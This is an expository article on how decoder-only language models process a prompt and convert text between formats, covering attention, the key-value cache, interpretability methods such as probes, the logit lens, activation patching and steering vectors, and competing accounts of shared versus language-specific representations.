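# How decoder-only language models represent a prompt and turn one format into another

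## How a decoder-only model turns a prompt into a response

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. People often use the chat assistants and coding tools that run on these models to convert text from one form to another, such as a plain description into Python or a paragraph into a couplet. Nearly all of these models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design for machine translation, with one stack of layers for processing the source sentence and another for generating the translation. Most current language models are decoder-only, which means that a single stack handles the prompt (the text that the user supplies) and the response as one continuous sequence. The whole conversion therefore has to happen in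 that stack.

Suppose a user sends the request "write a function that adds the digits of a number". A correct answer is a short piece of code that returns 11 for the input 407. This example uses a model that developers have already trained to answer requests, and it omits the markers that chat software puts around each speaker's turn.

### From words to vectors

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The English-German model of Vaswani and colleagues used a list of about 37,000 tokens shared by both languages. Suppose each of the ten words in the request is one token (real tokenisers differ, and they split rarer words into pieces). The model looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding, and incorporates information about the token's position in the sequence. Without that, attention would have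 little information about whether "write" came before "number".

From then on the model keeps one running vector at each position, and every layer changes it by addition. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at some position on entering layer $\ell$, then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $F_\ell$ is whatever the layer computes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers pass results to one another through it. At any depth it is simply the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer actively cancels it. The vector is long, from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can store different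 things along different directions without colliding. The vector at "number" need not be about the word "number" only. Elhage and colleagues suspect that it often sets room aside for information about other tokens, which is how one position might come to hold something about the whole request.

Each layer has two components. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The network multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The word "function" can therefore affect what the model computes at "number" only if attention carries information about it there. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) presents evidence that the first layers join neighbouring tokens into whole words and names.

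### One step of attention

An attention head, the basic unit of attention, computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query at the current position with the keys at other positions, turns the resulting scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. With all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* style of writing it puts the mask in as an added term:

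$$\mathrm{Attn}(H)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

Here, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), $H$ holds the residual-stream vectors, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and $M$ is the causal mask. The mask is 0 for keys at the current position or earlier and minus infinity for keys at later positions. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the weights add up to 1. Finite scores get positive weights, and a score of minus infinity gets a weight of zero.

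In an invented example, the scores at the third token, "function", are 2 for "write", 1 for "a" and 0 for itself. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The later token "that" gets zero weight, however well its key would have matched. If the three value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's output is roughly (0.76, 0.33), which comes mostly from the value of "write". The model multiplies this output by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "function".

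Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. With 64-dimensional keys, scores of 2, 1 and 0 come from raw products of 16, 8 and 0. Without the division, "write" would get more than 0.999 of the weight. Training works badly when the weights are this lopsided because the gradients become tiny.

A layer runs many attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. Elhage and colleagues point out that how a head selects which positions to read from is separable from how it determines what to copy from them. Experimenters use this separation to cut the link between two positions without directly editing the vectors at either one.

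Because of the mask, the vectors at "write a function" are the same whether the user goes on to mention digits or vowels. If the user adds "in Python" at the end, the model computes its vectors for "adds the digits" without that information and does not update them later. Only positions from "in Python" onwards can combine information from both phrases.

### Prefill, the cache and decoding

After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector at "number" and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score per vocabulary entry. A softmax turns these scores (the logits) into probabilities. For example, `def`, the word that opens a Python function, might get 0.6 and "Here" might get 0.2. The surrounding software then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities.

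Engineers call this first stage prefill. The model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel, in one pass or a few, and *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) lists its two products: the first output token, and a store of the keys and values of every prompt token at every layer. That store is the key-value cache. Decoding follows, one token at a time. The model takes in `def`, computes a query, key and value for it at each layer, compares the query with everything in the cache, and arrives at a distribution for the token after `def`. *PrefillShare* (2026) writes the probability of a whole response $Y$ to a prompt $X$ as a product over these steps:

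$$P(Y\mid X)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid X,\,y_{<t})$$

Each step appends the new keys and values to the cache and leaves the existing entries unchanged.

The cache holds keys and values for every token rather than a summary of the prompt, so it grows as tokens are added. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives its size in bytes as the product of the number of layers, key-value heads per layer, numbers per head, tokens and bytes per number, multiplied by two because both keys and values are stored. For a model like Llama-3.1-70B, with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, that is about 320 KiB per token at two bytes per number. The ten-token request takes up about 3 MiB, and a prompt of 128,000 tokens about 40 GiB. The model therefore doesn't have to compress the request into one vector before it starts to write, though it could still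 gather much of the information at the last few positions.

Li and colleagues also describe a common optimization called prefix caching. When two requests begin with identical text, the server computes the keys and values for that text once and uses them for both. This works because the causal mask prevents later text from affecting the keys and values of the text before it.

In standard decoding, the model cannot change a token it has emitted or the existing cache entries. Suppose it has named the function `sum_letters` by mistake. It can add a comment that corrects the name, define a second function, or continue as if the name were correct, and later positions can give the mistaken token very little attention. All of these involve further tokens or new computation at new positions. The software around the model can discard the text and start a new run.

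The model also loses some information at every step, because it passes on the chosen token but not the probabilities 0.6 and 0.2. Each layer computes the keys and values it stores from the residual stream as it enters that layer, so what the last layer adds at one position can affect later positions only through the token it helped to select. Results from lower layers remain in the cache, where the layers above them can read them at every later step. A model can therefore in principle compute something at "number" that matters only twenty tokens later, if it does so in an early enough layer.

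### What counts as a conversion

Cross-format mapping means producing an output in one format that preserves content given in another. A format is the form the content takes, such as a natural language, a programming language, prose, verse or numerals. The digit request is an example because the English sentence and the Python code specify the same procedure.

Anyone can check whether a mapping has succeeded from the output alone, by running the code on 407 and looking for 11, or by having a bilingual reader compare two sentences. Which internal states produced the output is a separate question. Those states have at least three things to represent: the content (the sum of the digits), the target format (Python, which the user never named), and the operation, which is what the user wants done, such as write, explain or correct. Small edits to the request can change one of these and leave the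 others mostly the same. "Write a function that multiplies the digits of a number" changes the content, "write a JavaScript function that adds the digits of a number" changes the format, and "explain a function that adds the digits of a number" mainly changes the operation.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal case with two functions. $M$ maps an input in some data type, the paper's term for a format, to a representation of its meaning, and $V$ maps a representation of meaning back to a surface form. The paper calls this description implementation-agnostic. A model whose outputs exactly match $V$ applied after $M$ might have nothing inside that corresponds to either function, so correct Python output alone doesn't show that the model computes them.

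### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from the model's internal vectors. For example, they might collect the vectors at the last prompt position for a thousand requests, half answered in Python and half in JavaScript, and train a probe to predict the language of the answer. If the probe succeeds on new requests, the vectors contain that information in a form a small classifier can extract.

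However, the probe may have computed the property itself instead of reading it from the model's representation. *Excess Separability* (2026) repeats a point from earlier work that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input, so accuracy means little without a baseline. One baseline is a control task. To test a probe for parts of speech, *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) replaces the 17 real categories with 17 arbitrary labels, assigns each word one at random, and trains the same kind of probe on them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that this control suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build one for properties of sentences. The content of a request is a sentence-level property,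 so results from a probe for "adds the digits" are harder to trust than results from a probe for "is a noun". A failed probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

**The logit lens.** This method takes the last step of the model, the one that turns a final vector into probabilities, and applies it to a vector from the middle of the stack:

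$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and LayerNorm is the normalisation applied before it. The result is a ranked list of tokens for each layer. If "sum" ranked first at a middle layer and `def` ranked first at the last, the middle layer's vector would be closest to the output direction for "sum". The method needs no training, which is much of its appeal.

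It also assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is often false. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the method worked poorly on several model families. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average output differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the average outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens addresses this by learning a correction for each layer before unembedding. The Jacobian lens, a more recent variant in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead measures how a small change at a given layer affects present and later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. Its readouts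 are still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, so early layers may be doing computation that the lens cannot read. In their basic form, all these lenses produce only single vocabulary tokens, which are poorly suited to describing a procedure such as "take the digits one by one and keep a running total".

In **activation patching**, the experimenter changes a model's internal vectors to see how its output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal vectors. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one vector with its saved counterpart, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards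 "Paris". This is repeated for other layers and positions.

The choice of prompt pair determines what the experiment can find. Swapping the landmark traces the content, swapping the English prompt for an Italian one traces the language, and swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" traces which attribute the model retrieves. A patch between "adds the digits" and "multiplies the digits" would not reveal any component that deals with Python, because both runs involve Python.

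The direction of the swap also matters. Putting a vector from a working run into a broken one tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use toy circuits to show that the two tests can give different results. For example, if either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, breaking one has no effect. Real models contain backup attention heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual one, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Any finding also holds only for the kind of prompt tested.

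**Steering vectors.** A steering vector is a direction added to the residual stream, $h' = h + \alpha v$, to push the output towards some property. Researchers often obtain $v$ by subtracting the average activation on prompts without the property from the average on prompts with it. If adding a "JavaScript" direction turned Python answers into JavaScript, that would show that the direction can influence the format, but not that the model relies on it when choosing a language unaided, because a strong enough push may work through a mechanism that ordinary prompts never use. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect varies from sample to sample and sometimes goes the wrong way, that strong steering degrades the text, and that vectors transfer poorly to prompts unlike those they came from.

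### Information that is present and information that the model uses

A probe or a lens shows what an outside observer can decode from the model's vectors, but not whether later layers use that information. Confusing the two is probably the easiest mistake to make in this field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the evidence they need, using refusal of harmful requests as an example. A probe that predicts refusal shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, not that the layer computes it. If an intervention changes the refusal rate, that supports a claim about the intervention under the tested conditions, but doesn't show that anyone has found *the* mechanism.

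The direct way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which is the idea behind *Amnesic Probing* (2020). Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, did this in a setting where they knew the right answer in advance. They trained tiny transformers, with two layers of one head each, to continue strings of nested brackets. A probe could estimate how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but deleting the directions the probe relied on did not lower those models' accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its opening partner lowered accuracy on long-distance pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen link lowered it by 1.4.

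When the same researchers intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found that the nesting-depth directions helped determine where the head should attend. A direction that appears unused in one part of a model may therefore be used in another. The models are also very small, and the task comes down to finding one matching token, which may favour this kind of result.

The split is less clear in a larger model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B when the model is instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few active features out of thousands, and deleted some of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of answers,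 compared with 6% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random features. The gap was narrower across five resamplings, at about 10% against 6%, so the ordering looks more reliable than the 27% figure.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch in vision transformers trained to count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer positions, but patching those positions changed the model's answer. So even if a probe finds no trace of "Python" at the word "function", the model's choice of language may still depend on that position.

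## Three accounts of how one format becomes another

Researchers describe the conversion from English to Python, or from French to German, in three main ways. In the shared-meaning account, the model represents the content of the request in a form that belongs to no particular format, works on that representation, and then expresses the result in the target format. In the format-bound account, formats have separate regions inside the model, or pass through the language that dominated its training, and the model converts between them by a learned route between regions. In the token-by-token account, which starts from the decoding loop, the model never holds a finished program or translation, and computes each new token from the request and everything written since. Many researchers accept parts of more than one account, and the three conflict less than they first seem to.

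### Meaning first, then form

The semantic hub hypothesis of Wu and colleagues is the clearest statement of the shared-meaning account. Their functions $M$, from text to meaning, and $V$, from meaning to text, are the outer two of three steps. For a text $w_{1:t}$ in format $z$,

$$m^{\text{in}}=M_z(w_{1:t}),\qquad m^{\text{in}}\longrightarrow m^{\text{out}},\qquad \text{continuation}=V_z(m^{\text{out}}).$$

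Here $m^{\text{out}}$ represents the possible continuations of the text. Wu and colleagues expect the early layers to carry out $M$, the middle layers to turn $m^{\text{in}}$ into $m^{\text{out}}$, and the last layers to carry out $V$. Their scheme describes continuing a text in its original format, whereas a conversion needs one format's $M$ and another format's $V$. For the digit request, $m^{\text{in}}$ would represent a procedure that sums digits, and the Python version of $V$ would first produce `def`.

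If this is right, texts with the same meaning should have similar vectors in the middle layers. "Similar" is hard to judge in a space with thousands of dimensions, so Wu and colleagues compare two similarities:

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(M(a),M(b)\big)>\mathrm{sim}\big(M(a),M(u)\big),$$

where $a$ might be an English sentence, $b$ its Chinese translation and $u$ an unrelated Chinese sentence. A region of the model's representations where this holds is a shared space. The requirement is fairly weak. A translation only has to be closer than an unrelated sentence, and both vectors can still contain plenty of information about their own language. The name comes from neuroscience, where the hub-and-spoke model proposes that one region of the brain integrates what the areas for sight, hearing and so on supply.

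The idea long predates neural language models. Some designers of machine translation systems proposed an interlingua, a language-neutral representation of meaning between the source text and the target text. Translating directly among 10 languages takes 90 translators, one for each ordered pair. With an interlingua it takes 20, one into it and one out of it for each language. The designers had to specify the interlingua themselves, including every distinction that any of the languages might need. A language model would have to arrive at something similar only by learning to predict text, and it isn't obvious why it would.

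### The economy argument

The best reason to expect it is that sharing is cheap. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, consider text whose hidden source has several parts running side by side. To predict the next token, a model has to keep track of the state of every part. If part $n$ has a state with $d_n$ dimensions, there are two ways to do this:

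$$\text{all combinations together: } \prod_n d_n-1 \qquad\qquad \text{each part separately: } \sum_n (d_n-1)$$

With five parts of three dimensions each, tracking all the combinations takes 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the parts separately takes 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. The 1 is subtracted because the states are normalised, like probabilities that must add up to 1. Shai and colleagues' Factored World Hypothesis is that transformers have a bias towards the smaller form, with each part in its own set of directions, orthogonal to the others, even where the larger form would predict better.

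Tracking the parts separately loses no information if they are conditionally independent, so that each part's hidden state changes independently of the others given the token just observed. Otherwise, the model loses information about which states tend to occur together.

*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray et al., 2026) extends the argument to text from many sources that share a mechanism, such as programs in different languages that compute the same function. Suppose there are $K$ sources, the shared mechanism takes $s$ dimensions, and each source needs $u$ dimensions of its own. A model that represents the mechanism separately for each source uses $K(s+u)$ dimensions, while one that represents it once uses $s+Ku$, which is $(K-1)s$ fewer.

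As an invented example, suppose a model handles 10 programming languages, summing digits takes 8 dimensions, and each language's syntax takes 3. If each language has its own copy of the digit-summing computation, the total is $10\times(8+3)=110$ dimensions. If they share one copy, the total is $8+10\times 3=38$. Sharing uses 72 fewer dimensions because it removes nine of the 8-dimensional copies. An eleventh language would add 11 dimensions with separate copies and 3 with a shared copy. Both arrangements support the same predictions, so sharing doesn't reduce accuracy.

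Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on text that combined the outputs of five hidden parts into single tokens, with nothing to mark the parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's vectors. Tracking all the combinations would have needed 135 dimensions to reach the same share, and 242 in full. A model with a 480-dimensional residual stream also showed a strong bias toward fewer dimensions, although it had ample room for all 242. When the researchers replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which breaks the independence between parts, the models still settled on about ten dimensions first, then expanded later in training where the noise was heavier.

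These were four-layer models that were mostly given sequences of eight tokens, from sources the experimenters had built out of separate parts. What a program computes and which language it is in may not be separate parts in the same sense, though for the digit sum they nearly are. In a couplet, the need for a rhyme limits what the second line can mean, so a model that tracked content and format separately would lose information about how they constrain each other. Code isn't perfectly separable either. Christensen and colleagues allow for a correction where the choice between a loop and recursion depends on the tools the language offers.

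Another gap in the argument is that it gives a reason to store the mechanism once, but not to store it in a *neutral*, format-free representation. A model would save the same 72 dimensions if it kept its digit-summing mechanism in a form close to English and converted other formats into that form.

### Separate regions and learned routes

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) defend something close to that in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They distinguish three hypotheses: the model works in a space centred on English (or whatever its main training language was), in a language-neutral space, or in a space specific to the input language. They argue for the first. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-70B continues a French sentence about a boat on a lake. The logit lens shows the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" in intermediate layers before the model writes the French ones, but it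 doesn't show English counterparts for small grammatical words like *du* and *le*. So the proposed detour through English applies to only some words, even within one sentence.

Wu and colleagues contrast their own hypothesis with a stricter version of the format-bound account, in which the model divides its vector space into disjoint subspaces and processes each format in its own subspace. This is the 110-dimension arrangement, and the economy argument counts directly against it.

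The English-centred version is harder to dismiss. A model that has read far more English than Dutch will have learned more from English, and learning to connect Dutch to that knowledge is probably easier than learning it again separately. Training rewards predicting the right next word in the right language and never directly rewards a neutral representation. With ten languages, using one as a pivot takes nine routes in and nine out, slightly fewer than the ten each way that an interlingua needs. A pivot can lose distinctions, though. French and German both separate a familiar "you" from a polite one, and modern standard English doesn't, so a model that correctly carries this distinction from French to German can't be passing only English words through its middle layers.

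Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, propose a mechanism for the routes. The output of a feed-forward network is a sum,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i,$$

in which each neuron $i$ contributes a fixed vector $v_i$ multiplied by its activation $\alpha_i$. Tezuka and Inoue suggest that certain neurons respond to the language of the input, and that their vectors push the residual stream out of that language's region and into a shared one. Neurons in later layers push it back out towards the language of the answer. To find them, the researchers averaged the model's vectors for each region and ranked neurons by how much closer each one's contribution brought the residual stream to the target average.

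Tezuka and Inoue then switched off the 1,000 highest-ranked inward neurons in Llama-3-8B, about 0.2% of the total. Normally the vectors for an English sentence and its translation are more alike than those for two unrelated sentences. Switching off these neurons removed most of that difference, although more of it remained for Dutch and Italian, which start out close to English. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. This is decent evidence for learned routes, but much weaker evidence about where they lead, because Tezuka and Inoue assumed from earlier work that English serves as the shared space and so defined the centre of the shared region as the average of the English vectors and the other language's vectors.

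Models don't seem to need a dominant language to develop representations shared across languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a GPT-2 model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, that still developed shared representations in its middle layers. So a pivot language can't be the general explanation for sharing, though models with unbalanced training data may still use one. The circuits for determiners (words like "the"), however, stayed largely language-specific across the paper's training mixtures.

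Even if languages share a space, its layout may depend on which languages the model learned. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares 40 matched models of 310 million parameters each to isolate the effect of learning another language alongside English. In 32 comparisons, the bilingual models placed English concepts differently from the English-only models, by more than the English-only models differed among themselves. The difference remained after explicit alignment of the representations, and the same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the added language. This is evidence against a language-neutral layout but not against sharing, because one space could serve both languages and still be shaped by both.

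### One token at a time

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, give the token-by-token account a precise form. Their subject is reasoning tokens, the intermediate text that many models write before an answer, but they note that models generate the answer itself in the same way. Let $S_0$ be the user's input, $S_k$ the text after $k$ steps, and $G$ one complete run of the model, which produces one token. Then

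$$S_{k+1}=S_k\oplus G(S_k),$$

where $\oplus$ means that the new token goes on the end. Given the same text and the same random seed, $G$ always produces the same token. The text is therefore the only thing that has to pass from one run to the next. The key-value cache looks like an exception, but it contains nothing that the model couldn't recompute from the text, and engineers keep it to save time.

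Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they came in. Between resets, they can read the board and add one word. They might do several calculations in their head and write down only the result, or use abbreviations nobody else would understand. An observer who treats the board as a record of the person's thinking will miss some of it and may misread the rest.

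A direct conversion leaves the model even less room to write working notes. Levy and colleagues point out that training shapes the tokens of an answer to give the solution, so the model can't freely use them for notes. If it writes Python without reasoning first, it can put notes only in comments and perhaps in variable names. A couplet has no place for notes, so whatever the model works out about the second line, beyond the words themselves, has to be in its internal vectors.

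This account is strong in large part because nobody disputes the decoding loop. It also explains how a model could convert a long text without ever representing the whole result at once. A model translating a contract into German can attend to clause 14 when it reaches that clause, and it gains little from preparing the translation earlier.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) go further and conclude, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, that such a system can't plan. They argue that a system that spends constant time on each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Their example is deciding whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. This problem is semi-decidable, which means that a program can eventually confirm every "yes" but will search forever on some "no" cases. The model takes no longer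 over a hard theorem than over an easy one of the same length, so it can't be carrying out that search. They respond to the objection that the model could write out its steps by saying that this changes the original prompt.

This seems right as a claim about a single token and the hardest problems. The time per token isn't strictly constant, since attention has more positions to compare as the text grows, but Levy and colleagues note that the extra capacity is a fixed amount per token, whatever the token is. The claim implies much less about converting formats, because finding a word that rhymes with "night" is a small problem, and so is keeping track of the fact that a function should return a total. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) make a similar reply in *What's the Plan?* They observe that people also have limited planning ability but still plan ahead when they speak, and that earlier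 programs produced passable poetry with fairly simple tools.

The objection also applies to each run of the model separately, and a 200-token response takes about 200 runs. Kambhampati and colleagues don't treat conversion as beyond these models. In the system they propose, the model suggests plans and rewrites them in the syntax that an external checker needs. Their objection matters most when a conversion includes a hard search, as when a user describes a difficult puzzle and asks for a program that prints its solution. The model may then have to write the first lines of the program before it has solved any of the puzzle.

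### Which of the disagreements are real

Maar and colleagues define planning in two parts. In forward planning, the model's representation at one position encodes some property of a later token. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose the tokens in between. If a question has the answer "elephant", for example, the model might represent "elephant" at the question mark and then write "an" instead of "a". Planning is implicit if the representation is in the model's internal activations, and explicit if the model writes it out.

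A model can have a plan stored at an earlier position even if only the text persists. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "night", and the vectors at the line break after it already make "light" more likely as the last word of the second line. If we delete the whole cache and run the model again on the same text, the same vectors come back at the line break because of the causal mask, apart from rounding. The text determines the plan, even though no reader could find it there. Likewise, if the memory of the person at the whiteboard resets to exactly the same state every time, they will have the same idea whenever they read the first line, so they don't need to write it down.

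An experimenter can separate the effect of the cache from the effect of the text by adding a steering vector at the line break, which changes the cache but leaves the words of the prompt the same. If the second line then ends in a different rhyme, later steps must have used what was stored at the line break or something computed from it.

The token-by-token account is also compatible with shared meaning. In Wu and colleagues' scheme, $M$ takes the text so far and $V$ produces a continuation, so the model can repeat all three steps for every token without having to form a complete translation at any stage.

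The dispute between shared meaning and English-centred processing is harder to settle, partly because the two sides write down similar formulas. Schut and colleagues consider splitting the vector for a fact into a content part and a language part:

$$h(\text{capital of Canada})=h_{\text{Ottawa}}+h_{\text{English}},\qquad h(\text{hoofdstad van Canada})=h_{\text{Ottawa}}+h_{\text{Dutch}}.$$

Christensen and colleagues do the same for code. They write the model's state $Z$ as a constant plus one part each for the function $f$, the programming language $\lambda$ and the implementation strategy $s$:

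$$Z\approx Z_0+Z_F(f)+Z_L(\lambda)+Z_S(s).$$

In both cases the whole vector carries a format but its content part doesn't, so researchers can disagree about whether to call the vector shared or language-specific. Wu and colleagues expect the shared space to lean towards English in a model trained mostly on English. Given a Chinese text meaning "This paper is so hard to", for example, they expect the internal vector to be closer to the English word "write" than to its Chinese equivalent. They call this a shared space that English scaffolds, while Schut and colleagues would call it a decision made in English. The logit lens can't show which description is right, because a neutral concept that the model learned mainly from English text might well lie nearest to an English word.

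### Where the predictions differ

Steering is more informative because the three accounts predict different results. Schut and colleagues reason that if the space is neutral, topic steering vectors from English, French and Chinese should work about equally well on French text. If the space is centred on English, the English vector should work best, even better than the French one. If each language has a separate region, a vector from another language should do very little. Schut and colleagues report an advantage for English, while Wu and colleagues, who steered sentiment instead of topic, report that vectors from different languages worked about equally well.

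For code, the additive formula gives a sharper prediction. If two states differ only in the function, the language and strategy parts cancel:

$$Z(f^*,\lambda,s)-Z(f,\lambda,s)\approx Z_F(f^*)-Z_F(f).$$

If a model has one shared representation of what programs compute, an experimenter could measure how its state differs between "multiply the digits" and "add the digits" in Java and Rust, add that difference to its state for a Python request to add the digits, and get Python that multiplies them. This should fail if the model has separate regions for each language. A model with a shared representation should also be able to learn a new algorithm only from Python examples and then write it in other languages.

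Another test is to block attention to the request after prefill. The answer should get much worse if the model needs to read the request for every token, but not if it has already gathered what it needs into a prompt state, meaning information about the prompt held at its last positions before the response begins. Christensen and colleagues screened 26 models and found that the strongest coding models could still write many correct programs under this restriction. The result probably depends on the conversion. A short description of a function may fit into a few positions, but a contract full of names and dates seems unlikely to.

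If the model plans a rhyme at the line break, changing the vectors there should change the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. If it selects the rhyme only at the last word, the same change might still alter that word, but the words before it should mostly stay the same.

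## Whether a decoder-only model contains an encoder

The first transformer had a separate stack for the input, but most current language models don't. During prefill, however, a decoder-only model processes the whole prompt before it generates the response, which seems a lot like encoding it. How accurately "encoding" describes prefill depends on what an encoder can do that a causally masked stack can't, and on how much the difference matters in practice.

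### Two stacks and one stack

An encoder-decoder model has one stack of layers that processes the whole input and another that generates the output using the first stack's output. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides the model's attention into three modules. Encoder self-attention connects input tokens without a causal mask, so each position can use information from the positions before and after it. Decoder self-attention connects output tokens to earlier output tokens. Cross-attention connects output tokens to the input.

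In cross-attention, the queries come from one stack and the keys and values from the other. If $X$ holds the decoder's vectors at some layer and $H$ holds the encoder's final output, then

$$Q=XW_Q,\qquad K=HW_K,\qquad V=HW_V,$$

and the rest is ordinary attention. Suppose the model translates "They reached the bank of the river" into German. The encoder processes the seven English words in parallel, and the decoder then writes "Sie erreichten das Ufer des Flusses" one token at a time. At each step, every decoder layer first brings in information from the German words so far, then from the English sentence, and then applies its feed-forward network.

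According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), decoder-only models remove the encoder stack and the cross-attention path and keep a single causally masked stack. The same attention matrices then handle English-to-English, German-to-German and German-to-English attention.

Besides the mask, the designs differ in which version of the input the output positions can read. Every decoder layer in an encoder-decoder model, including the first, reads the encoder's finished output. In a decoder-only model, layer $\ell$ at a response position reads keys that the prompt positions computed at the same layer:

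$$K^{(\ell)}_{\text{cross}}=H^{\text{final}}W^{(\ell)}_K,\qquad K^{(\ell)}_{\text{self}}=H^{(\ell)}W^{(\ell)}_K.$$

The third layer at "erreichten" can therefore use only what the first two layers computed about "river". A result that takes twenty layers to compute is available only from the twenty-first layer up.

A prefix language model sits between the two designs. It has one stack, but its mask lets the prompt positions read one another in both directions. With $n$ prompt tokens, the mask for a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is

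$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } j\le \max(i,n)\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Setting $n$ to 0 gives the ordinary causal mask. For the seven-word sentence, the causal mask allows 28 of the 49 possible links between prompt positions (counting each position's link to itself), and the prefix mask allows all 49.

Researchers also use "prefix language modelling" to name a training objective, which is a separate choice. The prefix objective scores the model's predictions only for the tokens after a given prefix, while the causal objective scores its predictions for every token in the text.

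### A word that later text resolves

German has different words for the edge of a river (*das Ufer*) and a financial institution (*die Bank*), and even the article depends on which one the sentence means. A reader can't tell from "They reached the bank" alone and has to read on to the word "river".

An encoder can resolve the meaning of "bank" at the word's own position. Attention at "bank" uses information from "river", and the layer updates the vector at "bank" to move it towards the riverside sense. By the time the decoder starts, that vector can represent a riverbank.

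In a causal model, the vectors at "bank" are the same as in "They reached the bank before it closed", so the model has to resolve the ambiguity at a later token. An attention head at "river" can read from "bank" and build a combined representation there. When the model chooses the German article, a head at "erreichten" can read that representation, or it can read "bank" and "river" separately and combine them there. Either is enough for a correct translation. But the stored keys and values at "bank" stay ambiguous for the whole response, so any later step that reads them also needs information from "river". Pasting the sentence twice removes the problem, because the second "bank" comes after the first "river".

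Some evidence suggests that being unable to see later words measurably affects how a model represents a word. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) compares causal models with masked ones, which are encoders trained to fill in missing words, on verbs such as "must". In "she must be home by ten" the verb expresses a duty, and in "she must be home by now" it expresses a guess. The causal models did worse on sentences without preceding context, and the paper suggests that this may be because the masked models can see the words after the verb. However, the test compares vectors, and a vector taken at the verb can't contain anything a causal model works out later in the sentence, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model misinterprets the sentence.

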